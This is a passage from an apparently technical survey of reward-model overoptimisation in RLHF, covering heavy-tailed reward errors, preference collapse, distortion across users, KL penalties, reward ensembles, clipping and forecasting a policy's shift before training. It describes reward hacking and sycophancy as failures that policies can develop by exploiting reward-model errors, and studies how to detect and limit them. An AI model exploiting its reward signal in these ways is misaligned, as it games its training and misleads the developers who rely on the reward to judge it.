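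Independent normal noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall in gold reward. Gao and colleagues model the proxy as the gold reward plus such noise and derive the same shrinkage formula as above. Under that model, the gold reward keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly, so the proxies' errors must be of some other kind.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, so removing the separate reward model doesn't remove overoptimisation. Its experiments used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward.

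How far a policy can usefully move depends on how much preference data supports the reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models the task as picking the best of many responses whose true rewards are independent and normal. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, so the budget should grow with $\log M$. The proof uses the expected true reward given the data as its proxy. With such a proxy, increasing the budget eventually stops helping but does no harm. The true (gold) reward falls only if the proxy overestimates the reward relative to what the data support.

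Tests of the dependence on data used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on $M$ = 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, while $\sqrt M$ explained only 80.3%. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for the square root. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons roughly doubles $\log M$, so 500 times the data would justify only about twice the KL budget.

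### Rare responses with very large errors

KL regularisation works least well when the reward model makes very large errors on a few responses. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as true utility plus error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in $t$.

Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Errors above 10,000 then have a probability of one in 100 million under the reference policy. A policy that raises this to one in 1,000 gains at least 10 in average reward, while its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.01 nats. With a larger $t$, a policy can get the same gain with an even smaller divergence, so no value of $\beta$ prevents this kind of shift. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same shift would require a divergence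 of about 10 nats, and the KL penalty would exceed the gain for a large enough $\beta$.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If true utility is light-tailed, such policies are no more useful than the reference in the limit. Responses with extremely high proxy reward are so rare that making them a thousand times more likely leaves almost all of the policy's output unchanged.

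They also prove that the optimal policy's average utility grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero if error and utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other, utility has no upper limit, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution. Independence is the doubtful condition, since a reward model's errors probably depend on the quality of the response. Their unfavourable result is limited too, because it shows that bad policies with a high objective exist but not that training finds them.

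A language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its reward is bounded and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The relevant test is whether the rewards look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia-1.4B. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. Scores for random tokens also looked light-tailed for the Pythia-based model but were ambiguous for Starling.

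The next test was a search for token sequences that Starling overrated. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised average reward by less than 0.03. These reward models therefore seem safe from this failure, but the result is little evidence about future reward models or rewards from other sources, such as money earned by an agent.

### Preference collapse

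Even a perfect reward model can produce a policy that misrepresents people's preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes a reward that exactly reproduces people's choices under the Bradley–Terry model. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy's odds of giving one response rather than another equal the odds that people prefer it, multiplied by the reference policy's odds of giving it.

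Suppose people prefer tea to coffee by 70% to 30%, and $\beta=1$. If the reference suggests tea 90% of the time, the optimal policy suggests it 95.5% of the time. If the reference suggests tea 10% of the time, the optimal policy suggests it only 20.6% of the time, and most people get the drink they like less. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 causes a different distortion, in which the policy suggests tea 99.98% of the time even if the reference splits evenly.

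Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where the policy practically disregards a minority preference. When they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference policy often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This is weaker evidence of collapse than it may seem, because one opinion can be expressed in many ways and longer responses have much lower probabilities. An extreme ratio between two strings therefore needn't mean an extreme ratio between two opinions.

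One remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so that the policy matches the reward model's preferences. When the bonus was applied to every response, OPT-1.3B produced near-gibberish, with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF (lower perplexity means more predictable text). A revised version therefore uses the entropy bonus only for responses to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. The KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT.

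Whether a policy should give answers in proportion to how many people favour them depends on the question. This seems reasonable for choosing a drink, but a policy shouldn't give a false answer 30% of the time just because 30% of people support it.

### Comparisons between the wrong responses

When users disagree, a single reward model has to average over them, and comparisons don't directly reveal how much each person cares. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the resulting loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any allowed policy could give users to the average utility of the learned policy. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ measures how consistently people choose the response they prefer.

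With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\tau}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\tau}+1}{e^{\tau}-1}$$

This is 1.08 at $\tau=1$ and 5.0 at $\tau=10$. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback, a method based on a game between two policies, achieves this limit. For RLHF with a KL constraint, they find cases where distortion grows exponentially in $\tau$, and it can be unbounded if the two sampled responses in each comparison are correlated.

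*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) studies RLHF with clipped rewards and traces the exponential growth to the choice of comparisons. Let $B$ bound the log-ratio between the distribution that supplies responses for comparison and the reference policy. In a representative range of regularisation strengths, distortion is of order $\tau B$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the two distributions are the same, it is of order $\tau$, which is the best possible up to a constant. Distortion is therefore moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

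The mismatch can reverse the fitted ranking of two responses. Suppose response A has utility 1 for 60% of users and 0 for the rest, B has utility 0.4 for everyone, and C has utility 0.2 for everyone, so A has the highest average utility. With $\tau=20$, B beats C 98% of the time, while A beats C only 61% of the time. If nearly all comparisons involve C, the fitted reward of B is 3.6 higher than that of A. If people compare A and B directly, A wins 60% of the time, and its fitted reward is 0.4 higher than B's.

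Now suppose the reference policy produces only A and B, equally often. At $\beta=1$, the trained policy gives A 60% of the time after training on direct comparisons, but only 2.8% after training on comparisons with C. The comparisons with C change which of A and B the policy favours, even though it never produces C. A developer who keeps the supervised model as the reference therefore has a reason to keep comparisons of that model's responses in the data, as pooling does, instead of using only the newest policy's outputs.

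These results are worst cases, assume unlimited comparisons, and compare policies that treat all users alike. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. This lowered the average distortion for the worst-off group from 1.28 to 1.08 on people's ratings of four coffees. Changing $\beta$ can't achieve this, since the change applies to every user.

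### Raising $\beta$ or capping the KL divergence

The simplest way to make a policy less sensitive to reward changes is to increase $\beta$, which reduces the effect of every reward difference. The evidence that this improves the policy is mixed. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence reached, not on the size of the penalty. A larger penalty made training level off sooner, much like early stopping. They warn that this result could depend on other training settings.

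In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used noisier data, in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. With a single reward model, they needed a KL weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, which considerably lowered the final gold reward.

A developer can instead cap the policy's KL divergence from the reference. If both the old and the new policy stay within 0.02 nats of the reference on a prompt, Pinsker's inequality puts each within a TV distance of 0.1 of it, so they are at most 0.2 apart however much the reward has changed. But useful training usually needs a much larger KL divergence. A cap of 10 nats lets the policy always give any response with a reference probability of at least 1 in 22,000. If two such responses are nearly tied for the highest reward, a tiny change in the reward can flip the policy from one to the other,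 because the cap allows both.

Kwa and colleagues argue that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy that already exploits extreme errors under a cap gains more reward by exploiting worse ones than by improving its ordinary answers. They think its utility would probably end up close to the reference policy's, but this rests on a toy model.

Some training code clips the log-ratio in the KL penalty to keep rare samples from dominating. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that clipping limits each sample's contribution but introduces a bias in the objective that more data doesn't remove. Once a response's log-ratio passes the clipping threshold, the penalty for each sample of that response stops growing, so the regularisation is weakest where the policy has moved furthest.

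### Combining several reward models

A reward ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores. Coste and colleagues compared the average, the minimum, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They trained five reward models on the same data with different fine-tuning seeds, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard.

With best-of-$n$ sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum reward or penalising disagreement avoided overoptimisation with either kind of label, but averaging still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels. With PPO, the two conservative methods reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, prevented overoptimisation with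 no notable loss of gold reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion using human preference data. Ensembles beat single reward models, and combining reward models from different pretraining seeds worked better than varying only the fine-tuning seed. But habits that appeared with every seed, such as overlong summaries, remained. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores also worked worse than taking the average or the median. Their best ensembles require a lot of compute to train, because each member needs its own pretraining run, and every ensemble multiplies the compute needed for scoring.

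Averaging an ensemble of reward models mainly protects against changes that differ between members. If the seed gives each reward model an independent error, averaging five models cuts the variance of that error to a fifth. By the small-update formula, replacing all five seeds then causes about a fifth of the KL divergence that replacing the seed of one reward model used alone would cause. Errors that all members share don't shrink, and they don't appear in $\delta$ either, so a policy trained on an ensemble can be very stable and still be wrong.

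The minimum score across an ensemble of reward models responds differently to increases and decreases in its members' scores. If four reward models score a response 0.2 and the fifth wrongly scores it 0.9, the minimum is still 0.2, while the average rises to 0.34. An overrated response can be corrected by one member lowering its score, but correcting an underrated response requires every member with a low score to raise it. Using the minimum therefore partly avoids the trade-off between stability and correction, but it also suppresses good responses that a single member scores low.

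Taking the minimum over an ensemble also requires the members' scores to be comparable. Preference comparisons don't determine a reward model's offset, so one member could have the lowest score for every response. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the offsets by adding a small penalty during reward model training that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

### Clipping the reward or the update

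If the reward lies in a range of width $R$, no response's probability can exceed its reference probability by more than a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) lists clipping and rescaling among the existing defences against reward hacking. However, this limit is loose unless $R$ is small relative to $\beta$. For example, $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ give a factor of about 22,000.

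Clipping also gives the same reward to every response that scores above the upper limit, so the reference policy determines their relative probabilities. This may be safer than optimising for the highest score, but it discards real differences in quality.

Limiting the update itself controls the policy change more directly. The developer first subtracts a typical value of $\delta$ for the prompt, since the offset is arbitrary, and then clips the rest to between $-c$ and $c$. The span is now at most $2c$, so

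$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi')\;\le\;\tanh\!\left(\frac{c}{2\beta}\right)$$

Keeping the TV distance to at most 0.1 requires $c\approx0.2\beta$. But a single update can then change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most 1.5, so it can't halve them. Allowing the odds to halve requires $c\approx0.35\beta$, which raises the TV limit to 0.17.

Clipping only delays a large correction if the developer starts each update from the last clipped reward. With $c=0.02$, a correction of 0.1 takes five updates. An error that appears in one reward model but not the next moves the reward by 0.02 and then back. Clipping therefore suits a developer who expects real corrections to recur and errors not to. It is a poor choice for an urgent safety fix, where the developer could instead clip only increases in reward and apply decreases in full. Clipping reward updates, rather than the rewards themselves,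 appears to be untested in language models.

### Forecasting an update before training

The exact update $\pi'\propto\pi\,e^{\delta/\beta}$ suggests a way to preview a new reward model without training on it:

1. Sample $N$ responses to each test prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with both reward models and give response $i$ the weight $w_i=e^{\delta_i/\beta}$.
3. Divide the weights by their sum for that prompt, and use them to average any feature of interest, such as length or refusals.

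The weighted average estimates what the new optimal policy would do. Its reliability depends on how evenly the weights are spread, which the effective sample size measures:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals $N$ when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single response dominates. In the earlier example, 20% of responses cite a source and an update adds 0.1 to their reward. At $\beta=0.1$, a sample of 1,000 responses has an effective size of about 790. The forecast is that 40.5% of the new policy's responses will cite a source, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. At $\beta=0.01$, the effective size falls to 200 because nearly all the weight is on the responses with citations. Forecasts of the new policy's other properties then depend almost entirely on those 200 responses.

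The same weights give an estimate of the KL divergence from the new policy to the old one, namely $\log N$ minus the entropy of the normalised weights. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that this estimate exceeds the true divergence by less than $\log2\approx0.69$ on average, for any sample size. A large estimate is therefore good evidence of a large shift, but a small estimate is weaker evidence of a small shift because the estimate can never exceed $\log N$. With 16 responses per prompt, it can't go above 2.8 nats even if the true divergence is 20.

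Even a perfect effective sample size doesn't rule out a harmful change in the policy. If the sample misses a rare response like the earlier one that took over the optimal policy, all the weights may be equal, and the developer would forecast no change. A developer should therefore also search for responses with a large $\delta$, for instance by training a policy briefly on the new reward and scoring its outputs with both reward models.

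*How to post-train on a surrogate* proposes envelope sampling, a more systematic way to choose which responses experts should label. It favours responses that would become common if their score rose by as much as the developer considers plausible, even if they are rare now. In a simple model where many bad responses share a small total probability $\epsilon$, ordinary sampling needs roughly $1/\epsilon$ times as many labels as envelope sampling to find them all. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the reward with labels on ordinary samples left reward hacking in place, while labels on envelope samples reduced it.

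The forecast also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which it usually doesn't. One possible fix is to replace $\beta$ with an effective value estimated from a previous run. At the optimum, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ rises by $1/\beta$ for each unit of reward, so a developer can plot this log-ratio against reward for responses to the same prompt and take the inverse of the slope as the effective $\beta$. This should work if the relationship is roughly linear and the new run has the same starting point, length and settings.

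Forecasting by exponential weights follows from the theory, but it doesn't seem to have been tested directly on trained language models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) directly tests a simpler forecast, which predicts how much a behaviour will change during reinforcement learning by multiplying its frequency in the supervised model by its advantage under the reward and a constant for the training run. If the advantage is the behaviour's average reward minus the overall average, this is the first-order formula, $p(1-p)$ times the reward gap, with a fitted constant in place of $1/\beta$.

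The Beam team compared predicted and realised reward gains across 318 training runs. It also forecast how often a grader would detect misbehaviour, and reports that it accurately predicted the decline after changes to the reward function. The team used such forecasts to design filters and reward changes to reduce unnecessary formatting and heavy use of templates. A first-order forecast can't track a behaviour that grows from very rare to common, because it holds the starting frequency fixed.

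*PoEM* (2026) approximates the result of training on a candidate reward by combining policies already trained on other rewards. It needs the candidate reward only on a small calibration sample, but the approximation is trustworthy only when the existing policies cover the new behaviour well. No one has yet tested whether it can predict rare failures that the calibration sample misses.
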